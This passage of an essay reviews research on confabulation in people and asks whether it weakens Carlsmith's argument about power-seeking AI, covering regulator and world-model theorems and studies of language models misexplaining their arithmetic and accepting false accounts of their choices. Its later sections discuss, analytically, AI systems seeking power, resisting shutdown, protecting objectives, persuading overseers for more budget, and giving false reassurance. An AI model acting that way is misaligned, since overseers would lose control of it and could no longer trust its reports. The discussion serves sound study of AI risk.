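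Even an accurate report covers only part of what produced a choice. Morris and colleagues doubt that people can observe in detail how their brains add up the evidence for each option. They also acknowledge that real choices rarely come with a table of attributes, and that people may be less aware of influences nobody has listed for them. Someone viewing a flat may be influenced by the smell of the hallway or the weather that afternoon, and then give the rent as the reason for their decision.

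## What false explanations cost and what purposes they may serve

A woman may take a flat partly because she likes the smell of the hallway, say she took it for the rent, and still have chosen well. It is less clear whether she would have chosen better if she had known her real reasons. Psychologists can't easily test this, because they have no true account of her preferences to give her. But they can ask some people to think about their reasons before choosing, give others no such instruction, and compare the results.

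### Jams and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams. *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, describes the procedure. Seven trained tasters had scored 45 brands for *Consumer Reports*, and the experimenters bought the ones ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. After the students tasted a spoonful of each jam, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, knowing they would not have to hand in the list, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. A second experimenter, who didn't know which question a student had answered, then asked the student to rate each jam from 1 to 9.

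Wilson and Schooler measured how well each student's order matched the experts'. For five jams with no tied ratings, the measure is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank ÷ 20)

A student who swaps the experts' first and third jams, and also their fourth and fifth, scores 1 − (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 20, or 0.5. Random orders average zero. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, reports that students who had written about their major averaged 0.55, while those who had given reasons averaged 0.11.

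In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than did the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think the first group gave weight to the wrong things and the second saw less difference between the courses as a result of evaluating them.

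Wilson later acknowledged that disagreeing with experts about jam does nobody any harm. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore tested whether people came to regret their choices. The researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and picked one to take home while nobody was watching. An experimenter telephoned later, usually after about 25 days, and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for.

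| | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters (out of 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Rating of the chosen poster before choosing | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Later satisfaction (0 is the overall average) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues explain the change with the example of a woman looking at a painting of a haystack by Monet. She likes it without quite knowing why. When she tries to give reasons, it is easiest to say that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject, so she decides that she doesn't like the painting much after all. In terms of the weights that researchers fit to people's choices, putting her reasons into words has changed the weights. Here is an invented example with two attributes, one hard to describe and one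 easy:

| | Monet | Cat poster |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Joke | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value with usual weights (mood 0.8, joke 0.2) | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Value after giving reasons (mood 0.3, joke 0.7) | 0.27 | 0.62 |

She takes the cat poster home, stops thinking about reasons, and goes back to weighing its features as she usually does. The women's answers fit this account. Those who gave reasons listed about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although women who gave no reasons clearly preferred the art. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated 0.93 with her ratings.

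The account is harder to reconcile with the results for the 14 women who gave reasons and still chose an art poster. They should have been as happy as the women who chose an art poster without giving reasons, but their later satisfaction averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for that group. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, because the women's own choices determined the groups and some groups were tiny. The change in ratings also occurred mainly among women who had taken few art courses, which makes sense if people who know a subject can find reasons that match what they already feel.

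In both experiments, the harm came from consulting a poor account of one's reasons before choosing. Neither shows that accurate self-knowledge spoils a choice. If the woman had known exactly what drew her to the Monet, listing it would not have changed her preference. The students who wrote about their major agreed fairly well with the experts without explaining their judgments, so people can apparently judge well without an account of how they do it.

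### How general the effect is

Newell and Shanks point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have confused one jam with another. Five students in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to support a conclusion. Newell and Shanks also argue in the MIT Press Reader that the students knew the immediate basis of their ratings, because the ratings matched the reasons they had just given. They add that few studies show that giving reasons makes choices objectively worse rather than just different.

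In a later experiment by the psychologist Nalini Ambady, people watched very short clips of college teachers and judged how effective the teachers were. Those who spent a minute listing reasons before each rating were much less accurate than those who rated the teachers immediately. Waiting a minute without listing reasons didn't have this effect, which makes delay a less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy. Counting backwards from 1,000 in nines while watching didn't reduce accuracy either.

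The effect also depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning worsened people's judgements on an "intuitive" task and improved them on an "analytic" one. This agrees with Russo and colleagues' finding that thinking aloud helped students compare gambles. Wilson and colleagues expect no harm when the plausible reasons are also the real ones, as they probably are for someone choosing a can opener.

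*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, found that explaining judgments neither helped nor hurt. The researchers asked 144 people to estimate how poisonous various cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. On 20 of 250 practice trials, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. The features combined by multiplication, which people find hard to put into a rule, so the researchers expected explaining to hurt accuracy. It didn't, and the data on practice errors were about five times as likely if there was no difference between the groups as if there was one. In a second experiment with 110 people and a simpler rule, explaining didn't help. But these participants explained their estimates after making them and then learned the right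 answer, safeguards that someone choosing a poster lacks.

Some psychologists went further and proposed that people choose best when they stop thinking and let an unconscious process decide, but later research did not reproduce an early result that supported this. In the early study, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the cars. *On making the right choice* combined a meta-analysis with a large replication attempt, in which about 60% of nearly 400 people chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted, according to the MIT Press Reader. Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014) describes a poster experiment in which people who chose immediately were no more satisfied later than people who thought carefully. The jam and poster studies are therefore evidence against trusting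 hasty reasons about matters of taste, but they are poor evidence that people should avoid thinking before they choose.

### Why people might explain themselves inaccurately

If people can choose well without a true explanation, their explanations may mainly serve some purpose other than guiding choices. In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. To persuade someone, a speaker needs reasons the listener will accept, whether or not they describe how the speaker decided. On this view, the shopper praised the knit because an interviewer would accept it as a reason for buying stockings.

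Mercier tested part of the theory in 2016 with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the Lund researchers, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall. People solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice this rejected their own argument. People seem to demand less of reasons when they give them themselves. However, people also reason alone, about routes and repairs, with nobody to persuade. The theory also better explains why a speaker would offer a good-sounding reason than why she would believe it was the true cause.

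Reasons can also persuade the person who gives them, as they did the women who took home a cat poster. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that thinking about reasons changes people's moral judgements. Some theories treat these reasons as afterthoughts, which would imply that thinking about them should hardly change the judgements.

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more effectively. Someone who believes a false story doesn't have to keep track of the truth, as a liar does, and is less likely to look nervous. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele told some people that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well on a test. These people became more confident about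 their results before they met anyone, and greater confidence made them more convincing.

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that believing a lie makes it easier to deceive others. A common objection is that people detect lies only slightly more often than chance in laboratory tests, so a liar would gain little by believing the lie. They reply that most such tests involve strangers with little at stake, and that friends and relatives are harder to fool. Their theory best fits flattering explanations, such as when someone protects his reputation by denying that other bystanders discouraged him from helping. It fits less well when a shopper denies preferring the right-hand side of a table, because he gains nothing by hiding that preference.

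Cushman's account in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) covers such neutral cases. In Cushman's sense, a person rationalises when they act first and then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Habits, instincts and social customs often contain useful information that people have never put into words. By asking what would justify a habit, a person can turn that information into a belief and use it elsewhere.

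Suppose a driver always leaves work by the back road, out of a habit she formed because the main road was usually jammed. When a colleague asks why, she says she thinks the main road will be jammed. She had no such thought when she chose the road, so her explanation of her choice is false. But her belief about the traffic may be true, and she can now use it to advise a visitor or to plan for a day when the back road is closed.

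Her new belief is only as good as the habit. If the jams ended when some roadworks did, she will mislead the visitor. Whether it pays to rationalise depends on how often habits still fit the world:

smallest share of habits that must still fit = cost of a false belief ÷ (cost of a false belief + benefit of a true one)

If a true belief about traffic saves someone 10 minutes and a false one wastes 30, they gain on average only if more than three quarters of such habits still fit current conditions. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a reply to Cushman, argues that Cushman has no good grounds for supposing that rationalisations are mostly right, and that rationalising is unlikely to help in many important areas of life. Another reply, *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020), objects that rationalising puts errors into the mental map that people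 need for planning. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) denies that making up reasons after acting is the typical form of rationalisation.

Cushman also draws on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. In a classic experiment, people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion then move towards the view they defended, apparently to make sense of what they did. This evidence is weaker than it looked in 2020. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a test of the effect by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. The theory predicted that people who felt free to refuse the essay would change their attitudes more than people with less choice, but they did not. Writing the essay may still change people's attitudes, but the result gives little support to the idea that the change comes from justifying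 a free choice.

Bortolotti defends confabulation on more modest grounds. The shopper has no way of knowing that position influenced her, so she can only confabulate or say nothing. Giving a reason lets her keep a sense of herself as competent and largely coherent. Bortolotti argues that an accurate explanation could not do this so easily, and saying "I took it because it was on the right" would make her sound foolish.

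The comparison leaves out a third possibility, sincerely saying "I don't know." Bortolotti thinks people can seldom recognise their ignorance, and the shoppers' worried glances when the interviewer mentioned position support this. But to show that the false reason itself helps, researchers would have to compare people who confabulate with similar people who admit that they don't know. Bortolotti also accepts that one ill-grounded explanation tends to lead to others. For example, a shopper who attributes their choice to the knit may come to believe that this brand knits better than its rivals.

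The philosopher Jefferson finds both benefits and costs when people wrongly credit themselves with moral motives. Suppose a man gives to charity because the collector embarrassed him, but explains that he cares about the cause. He may give again next year to be consistent with his explanation, much as people who accepted a switched photograph of a face as their own choice tended to choose that face later. If he had refused and explained that charities waste money, the same wish to be consistent could make him less generous.

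### What a false explanation does to later decisions

A false explanation that comes after a choice can't make that choice any worse. But it can mislead the person later when she tries to correct a mistake, teach somebody else or plan ahead, because she may then need to know the real cause.

An insomniac might change one thing a week to find out which of five possible causes is keeping her awake. If she knows the cause, she needs one week. If she has no idea and tries the five in random order, she needs three weeks on average. If she is sure the cause is stress when it is an overheated bedroom, she wastes the first week and then needs an average of two and a half more. The false explanation delays her by only half a week on average compared with admitting ignorance, provided she gives it up when it fails. If she explains the failure away, she may never try cooling the bedroom.

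A false account can do more damage to a pupil than to the person who gives it. In an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, some participants seemed to judge each new bug by its similarity to bugs they remembered, while others seemed to give each feature a weight and add them up. On a scale from 0 to 50, typical errors in the three groups were between 4.8 and 5.3 for participants who relied on memory and between 6.2 and 7.1 for those who added up features. If someone who judges by memory believes she is adding up features, and teaches a beginner to do so, she will go on judging well because her own estimates don't depend on the rule, but the beginner will have learned the worse method. The researchers didn't test this, and part of the gap may exist because better learners relied on memory. Still, the possibility is a good reason to check an expert's advice against what the expert does.

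People who misunderstand how they make up their minds also plan badly. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) reports seven studies in which people expected to examine more evidence before judging things such as foods, job candidates' work and possible partners than they actually did. As a result, they overvalued long trial periods, paid too much for decision aids and worked too hard to impress others, who decided sooner than expected.

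In the poster study, the women who had given reasons rated their favourite poster 8.4 out of 9 before choosing, slightly above the comparison group's 7.9. Those ratings suggested they would be at least as happy with their poster a month later as the comparison group, but their satisfaction was about half a standard deviation lower. Wilson and Suzanne LaFleur also found that people who analysed their reasons for acting in a certain way became less accurate but more confident in predicting whether they would do it. People's accounts predict later choices well when the accounts are fairly accurate, as in Cash and Oppenheimer's study of choices among homes.

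People can often predict their own behavior by remembering what they usually do, without knowing what causes it. A shopper who has bought the same stockings every month will probably buy them again, whatever she thinks her reason is. But if the shop rearranges its shelves and she believes she likes the knit, she will wrongly expect to buy the same brand, when she is more likely to pick up whatever is now on the right.

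## Whether capable agents need accurate self-knowledge

A shopper who is wrong about why she buys a brand of stockings may still run a company well. If a machine could be just as capable and just as wrong about itself, that might seem to weaken a well-known argument about the dangers of advanced AI, which concerns systems that understand their position in the world. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument in six steps: (1) by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful systems of this kind; (2) people will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that merely look good enough to use; (4) some systems in use will therefore seek power in harmful ways; (5) they will eventually disempower almost all of humanity permanently; and (6) this will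 be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, a philosopher, put the probability of all this at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% the following year.

### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion.
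- Agentic planning means using models of how the world works to decide how to reach an objective, and then acting on the decision.
- Strategic awareness means that those models represent "with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining" power over people and the real world.

Roughly, a strategically aware system can predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use these predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the board. Carlsmith doesn't require any particular mechanism, so a system qualifies if it behaves enough like a strategically aware planner that people can predict its behavior by treating it as one.

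Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect such systems. The most important is that strategic awareness is useful. Anyone using a machine to pursue business, military or political goals will want it to recognise who holds power and how to get things done. Second, current training methods may produce strategic awareness whether or not a task requires it, since a system that learns from huge amounts of internet text will probably learn a lot about its own situation. Third, strategic awareness may be hard to prevent, because a sophisticated system might work out strategically important facts from information that looked harmless to its designers.

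None of these reasons implies that every capable system must be strategically aware. Carlsmith thinks that tasks such as translating languages or classifying proteins may not require it. He also warns that people have often been wrong to argue that AI systems will need an ability for a task because humans use it. Self-driving cars in 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that one might have expected driving to require. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk*, an essay on the same argument, assumes that any system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately. That is reasonable for strategy, but it gives little reason to expect the same of systems that are superhuman only at chemistry.

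### The counterargument from confabulation

Research on confabulation suggests a reply to Carlsmith:

1. People are competent agents.
2. People often misreport the causes of their choices.
3. So competence does not require accurate causal self-knowledge.
4. So a capable AI system may lack the self-understanding that the argument about power-seeking assumes.

People act competently, and they also explain their actions wrongly, but they may not do both on the same occasion. To show that people can be competent without knowing why they act as they do, a study has to include someone who does a task well and explains it wrongly. The stocking study doesn't show this, because no pair was better than another. Choosing the more attractive of two strangers' faces doesn't show it either, because that choice has no right answer.

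Maier's two-cord experiment is better evidence, because people solved a difficult problem and most of them left the hint out of their explanations. The split-brain patient P.S. also chose correctly and explained his choice wrongly, although his brain was not intact. The people who drew with a hidden hand are weaker evidence, because they misreported how the hand moved, not why they were moving it. These cases show that people can perform some tasks well without accurate causal self-knowledge.

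The claim that people can do without accurate self-knowledge in general is weakest for agentic planning, the activity that worries Carlsmith. His typical examples include arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco and designing part of a particle collider. People do such things deliberately and are aware of many of their reasons. Under similar conditions, Morris and colleagues found that people choosing between homes knew fairly well what mattered to them. Most of those people still got part of their decision rule wrong, so deliberate choice evidently doesn't require a complete account of one's reasons. But nobody has shown that people can carry out long and complicated plans while being badly wrong about their reasons at every stage.

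A false report also doesn't prove that the speaker lacks accurate self-knowledge. Some people who give reasons for choosing a switched photograph have noticed the switch and are playing along. The counterargument works only if people believe the false things they say about themselves.

### Knowing one's situation without knowing one's motives

Even if all these difficulties could be overcome, the conclusion about AI would not follow. The research concerns causal self-knowledge, whereas strategic awareness mainly requires situational self-knowledge.

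To work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, a system needs to know that it is a program running on certain computers, who can shut those computers down, what it could do about that, and how people would react. It doesn't need to know which part of its training made it want to keep running. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly lists situational awareness as a precondition for power-seeking, and defines it as a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explains that such conditions matter because an AI system can consider a takeover plan only if it knows enough about the world to recognise one.

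| Kind of self-knowledge | In a healthy person who misexplains a choice | In a system that plans to gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Wrong or missing | Mostly unnecessary |
| Ability | Usually adequate | Necessary |
| Control model | Good | Necessary for any body or equipment it controls |
| Situational | Intact | Necessary |

The shopper who praised the knit had situational self-knowledge (she knew where she was) and ability self-knowledge (she knew what she could do). The dentist who kept leaving hospital lacked situational self-knowledge, patients unaware of their paralysis lacked ability self-knowledge, and both got into trouble. The human evidence therefore suggests that a system lacking either kind would be bad at gaining power, but also at many other things. It doesn't suggest that a system can be highly capable in the real world without them.

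One can defend the conclusion about AI on other grounds. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work out of systems that lack strategic or situational awareness, or that care only about the short term. That may be true, but it depends on how people design and use AI systems, so the experiments with stockings have no bearing on it.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

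Another approach is to ask what mathematics requires of a successful agent. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, addressed this question for regulators, meaning anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a control tower directing aircraft. Their result concerns the thing that the agent regulates, and is much narrower than the title's apparent claim that every competent agent must understand things.

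In their set-up, the state of a system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by entropy, which is lower when outcomes are more predictable:

entropy = − sum of (probability of each outcome × logarithm of that probability)

If the same outcome always occurs, the entropy is zero. A regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common of the two. The best regulators therefore never vary their response to a given state in a way that changes the outcome, and the simplest of them never vary it at all. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, in the sense that the system's state determines what the regulator does.

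Their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant shows what this model covers. The regulator is the set of relevant variables in the hunter's brain, and the system is everything else that affects the bird and the gun. Because the hunter's posture affects where the shot goes, Conant and Ashby count it as a disturbance, like the wind. The hunter must allow for his own stance, but the theorem doesn't require him to know why he hunts.

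The theorem is weak even as a claim about the outside world. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators aren't models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post, the researcher John Wentworth says their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. Their proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that merely copies what it sees counts as a model. A regulator that always does the same thing also counts as one.

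Wentworth shows that a regulator must store a model of the system under four conditions: it makes the best possible decisions, it receives information before it knows what decision it will face, it stores as little of that information as it can, and the later decisions are varied enough that any difference in what it learned could matter. A traveller who can take one page of notes to a city, before she knows what she will do there, is in a similar position. Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to a set of probabilities for the possible states of the system. These include facts about the regulator only if those facts are part of the system.

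Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that applies to every successful regulator, including an animal that keeps its own body temperature steady. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The model in this theorem is of the environment, even when the agent regulates itself.

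The model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues point out that their theorem covers a doorstop, which an observer could interpret as having an unchanging belief about the door. They contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They stress that the observer chooses the interpretation. Their result is compatible with an agent that has no account of itself.

### World models in general agents

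In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and a "world model" is an approximation of these probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of several steps, such as finding an engineer and then alerting them. If it does nearly as well as the best possible agent on goals with enough steps, anyone who knows its choices can derive a world model from them.

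The method is to give the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 30% of the time. An experimenter asks the robot to achieve one of two results in its next ten pushes: the door opens at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. When *k* is 2, "at most" has a 38% chance of being right, so a competent robot picks "more than". When *k* is 3, "at most" has a 65% chance, so the robot switches. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about three times in ten, without asking the robot anything.

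Richens and colleagues also calculate how large the error can be:

largest error = √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)))

Here *p* is the true probability, *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *d* is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. With *p* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of *p* if the agent can handle 101 steps and within about 3.5 if it can handle 401. In tests with a simulated environment of 20 states, the method still worked fairly well when the agent failed some goals completely, as long as it did well on average. But an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly without a world model.

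The theorem does involve one kind of self-knowledge. The probability that a push opens the door depends partly on the robot, since a stronger robot might succeed more often. The model must also include the robot's battery level if that affects what happens next. An agent that is good at many long tasks must therefore contain some information about its own abilities and condition. But the process that chooses its actions isn't part of the environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has a model of why it chooses as it does.

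The theorem doesn't establish strategic awareness either. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's choices encode a world model. They haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that people can regard almost any method of choosing actions as implicitly containing one. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Permanent shutdown breaks this assumption because the agent can't act to reverse it. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the event that matters most in arguments about self-preservation.

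*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't observe everything. These agents can achieve a goal without knowing that they have achieved it. A robot with a faulty camera might wander into the right room and not recognise it. So even an agent that provably contains accurate information about its world may be unable to tell how well it is doing.

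### An agent that misdescribes its own rule

A hypothetical case shows when a false account of oneself starts to matter. A software agent places one purchase order a week for a company. Each week a manager gives it a list of suppliers, with the one most likely to deliver on time at the top. The agent always orders from the first supplier on the list but believes it chooses the lowest price. This belief fits most of its record, because the first supplier is also the cheapest in 80 weeks out of 100. In each of the other 20 weeks, a less reliable supplier is $50 cheaper.

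Suppose the first supplier on the list delivers late 5% of the time, the cheaper alternatives deliver late 25% of the time, and each late delivery costs the company $1,000. The agent does well. Then the company opens another office and asks the agent to write instructions for a second agent. The first agent sincerely writes "choose the lowest price", and the second agent follows that instruction.

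| Over 100 orders | First agent, by position | Second agent, by price |
|---|---|---|
| Paid above the lowest price | $1,000 | $0 |
| Expected late deliveries | 5 | 9 |
| Cost of late deliveries | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Total extra cost | $6,000 | $9,000 |

The first agent's mistake about itself cost nothing while it was placing its own orders, but it costs the second office $3,000 for every 100 orders. The first agent would also order badly if the manager started sorting the list alphabetically, because it would keep choosing the first name. Its belief about price would not help it work out what had gone wrong. If the company had copied the whole agent instead of its instructions, the copy would have worked well for as long as the list stayed in the same order.

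Accurate causal self-knowledge was therefore useful to this agent but not necessary for its daily work. Usefulness is also Carlsmith's main reason for expecting strategic awareness, and developers often want abilities that a task doesn't strictly require. If agents that understand their own choices are better at delegating work and correcting mistakes, developers have a reason to train that understanding into them, even though people often manage without it. Carlsmith's warning about arguing from humans to machines applies to inferring that AI systems can do without accurate self-knowledge because people can, just as it applies to inferring that they will need an ability because people need it.

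People also have a lot of help. Shops take back unwanted goods, accountants check the books, and hospital staff go after a patient who walks out. Carlsmith remarks that a person with no education and no help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Some of the competence in the counterargument's first premise therefore comes from institutions, which can make up for people's errors about themselves. An AI system that acts quickly, with nobody checking its work, might need more accurate self-knowledge than an office worker does, but it might need no more if its work goes through the same checks as an employee's.

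### Seeking power for unknown reasons

Suppose the purchasing agent planned to control more of the company's budget. It would need to know that the finance director approves budgets, what might persuade her, and that she could cut off its access. Its false belief about how it chooses suppliers would hardly matter.

This is true of power-seeking more generally, because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith uses "instrumental convergence" for the expectation that strategically aware planners with problematic objectives will, by default, seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. An agent that is wrong about what it ultimately wants can still be right that money, computing power or continued existence would help. A man who thinks he wants a promotion for his family's sake, but really wants the status, will still try to get promoted.

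Carlsmith's discussion of evolution provides a larger example. People have long pursued sex and social status, and these motives helped their ancestors pass on their genes. But nobody had the concept of a gene until very recently, so people transformed much of the planet without knowing where their motives came from.

Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning or awareness and doesn't require the system to know anything about itself. A system that reliably brings about some result in many complicated circumstances may keep doing so in a new situation where gaining power is the way to do it. Carlsmith finds this version less convincing than the one with planning, and thinks it weaker still if developers trained the system to get results without any visible power-seeking.

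Even a strategically aware system may have no good reason to seek power. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that the system must care about the consequences of its actions over a long enough period, and must judge its best plan for gaining power to be better than its best alternative, given what could go wrong. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but finds it much less clear that incentives will favour power-seeking. A system's preferences have to guide its choice between these plans, but it need not be able to describe those preferences correctly.

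The counterargument does have some force against more elaborate forms of power-seeking. Carlsmith expects many agents to try to prevent changes to their objectives, but an agent that is wrong about its objectives may protect the wrong ones. If it builds a successor, it may give the successor the objective it thinks it has, as the purchasing agent did with its instructions. It also can't deliberately hide a motive it doesn't know about. Carlsmith further requires an agent to be consistent enough to carry out later what it decides now. He contrasts this with people who resolve to go to the gym every day and don't. An agent that misjudged its own motives might also misjudge whether it would stick to a long plan.

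An agent with poor self-knowledge may be less able to plan a deception, but it may also sincerely give its overseers false reassurance. If the manager asks the purchasing agent whether it would switch to a cheaper supplier, it will say yes, and a search for signs of lying will find none. The manager would learn more by shuffling the list of suppliers and seeing which one the agent picks.

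## Where the comparison between people and AI systems fails

The purchasing agent is imaginary, but researchers can run the same kind of test on real language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Like the shopper, these models explain themselves fluently whether or not they are right. They differ from her in where their explanations come from, what records they have, when they reason and how they find out what they are. Some of these differences make accurate self-knowledge more likely than the human evidence suggests, and others make it less likely.

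### Explanations borrowed from people

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the activity inside the model and found two parallel calculations. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If, for example, the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1.

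The model's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, as when P.S. chose the shovel. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations. It had to learn to do sums internally without such help, so it developed its own method. This training did not require the explanation to match the method.

People also borrow explanations, according to Nisbett and Wilson. They borrow them from other people, whose minds work in much the same way, so a borrowed explanation has a good chance of being true. A child who says that she carried the 1 probably did, because her teacher taught her both the method and the words for it. A language model's explanations also come from people, who may do the task quite differently. Accurate causal self-knowledge is therefore less likely in a model than the human case suggests, at least for anything the model does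 in its own way.

The addition result comes from one fairly small model. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours. The model might also be answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind, as Swati did with the stockings. "How did you work that out?" can be a request for a method the listener could use. The researchers could check by asking the model whether it had made a rough estimate.

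### A transcript to reread

Someone who is handed a switched photograph can check it only against her memory of the one she chose. A language model can look up what it chose, because it receives the conversation so far as input each time it adds to its reply. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested both people and models with switched choices.

In the experiment, 50 online raters each read 20 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message, and picked the better one. AI developers use such choices to train a "reward model" that predicts which reply people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the language model. For four of the pairs, the next page showed only the reply that the rater had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice.

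Raters missed 91% of the 200 switches, close to the 87% in the original experiment with faces. One rater chose a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The page then switched it for a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised that reply for "specific and accurate information".

Nine raters never objected to a switch but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so they had noticed more than they reported at the time. Wu argues that covert detection makes no difference to developers, who collect only the rater's choice, but it affects how many raters were confabulating. The 91% figure also doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary ratings are wrong, because nobody switches the replies in ordinary work.

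Wu then gave 15 language models 200 pairs of replies each. After a model had chosen a reply and explained why, Wu falsely told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. In another version, the models at first gave only their choice.

| Who chose | What they could consult | False account accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 human raters | Memory | 91% |
| Nine of the 15 models | Their choice and reasons | At most 1.5% |
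| The other six models | Their choice and reasons | 4.1% to 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine | Its choice and reasons | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Its choice only | 51.7% |

The comparison favours the models because they can reread their earlier answers. People who could reread their own notes would presumably have caught most of the switches too. Wu concludes that models often catch a false account by checking it against the text of their earlier answer rather than by monitoring themselves. The result for DeepSeek-R1 supports this, since it accepted significantly more false accounts when it could not read its earlier reasons. It could still read its choice, however, so a model can also fail to use a record it has. Three other models also accepted significantly more false accounts without their reasons, while six still rejected nearly all of them.

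Models that accepted a false account of their choice could explain it as readily as people do. DeepSeek-V3 first preferred one reply because it steered the discussion towards a solution. When Wu told the model that it had preferred the other reply, it praised that reply for staying focused and criticised its real choice for going off on a tangent. Models were more likely to do this when their original preference was weak.

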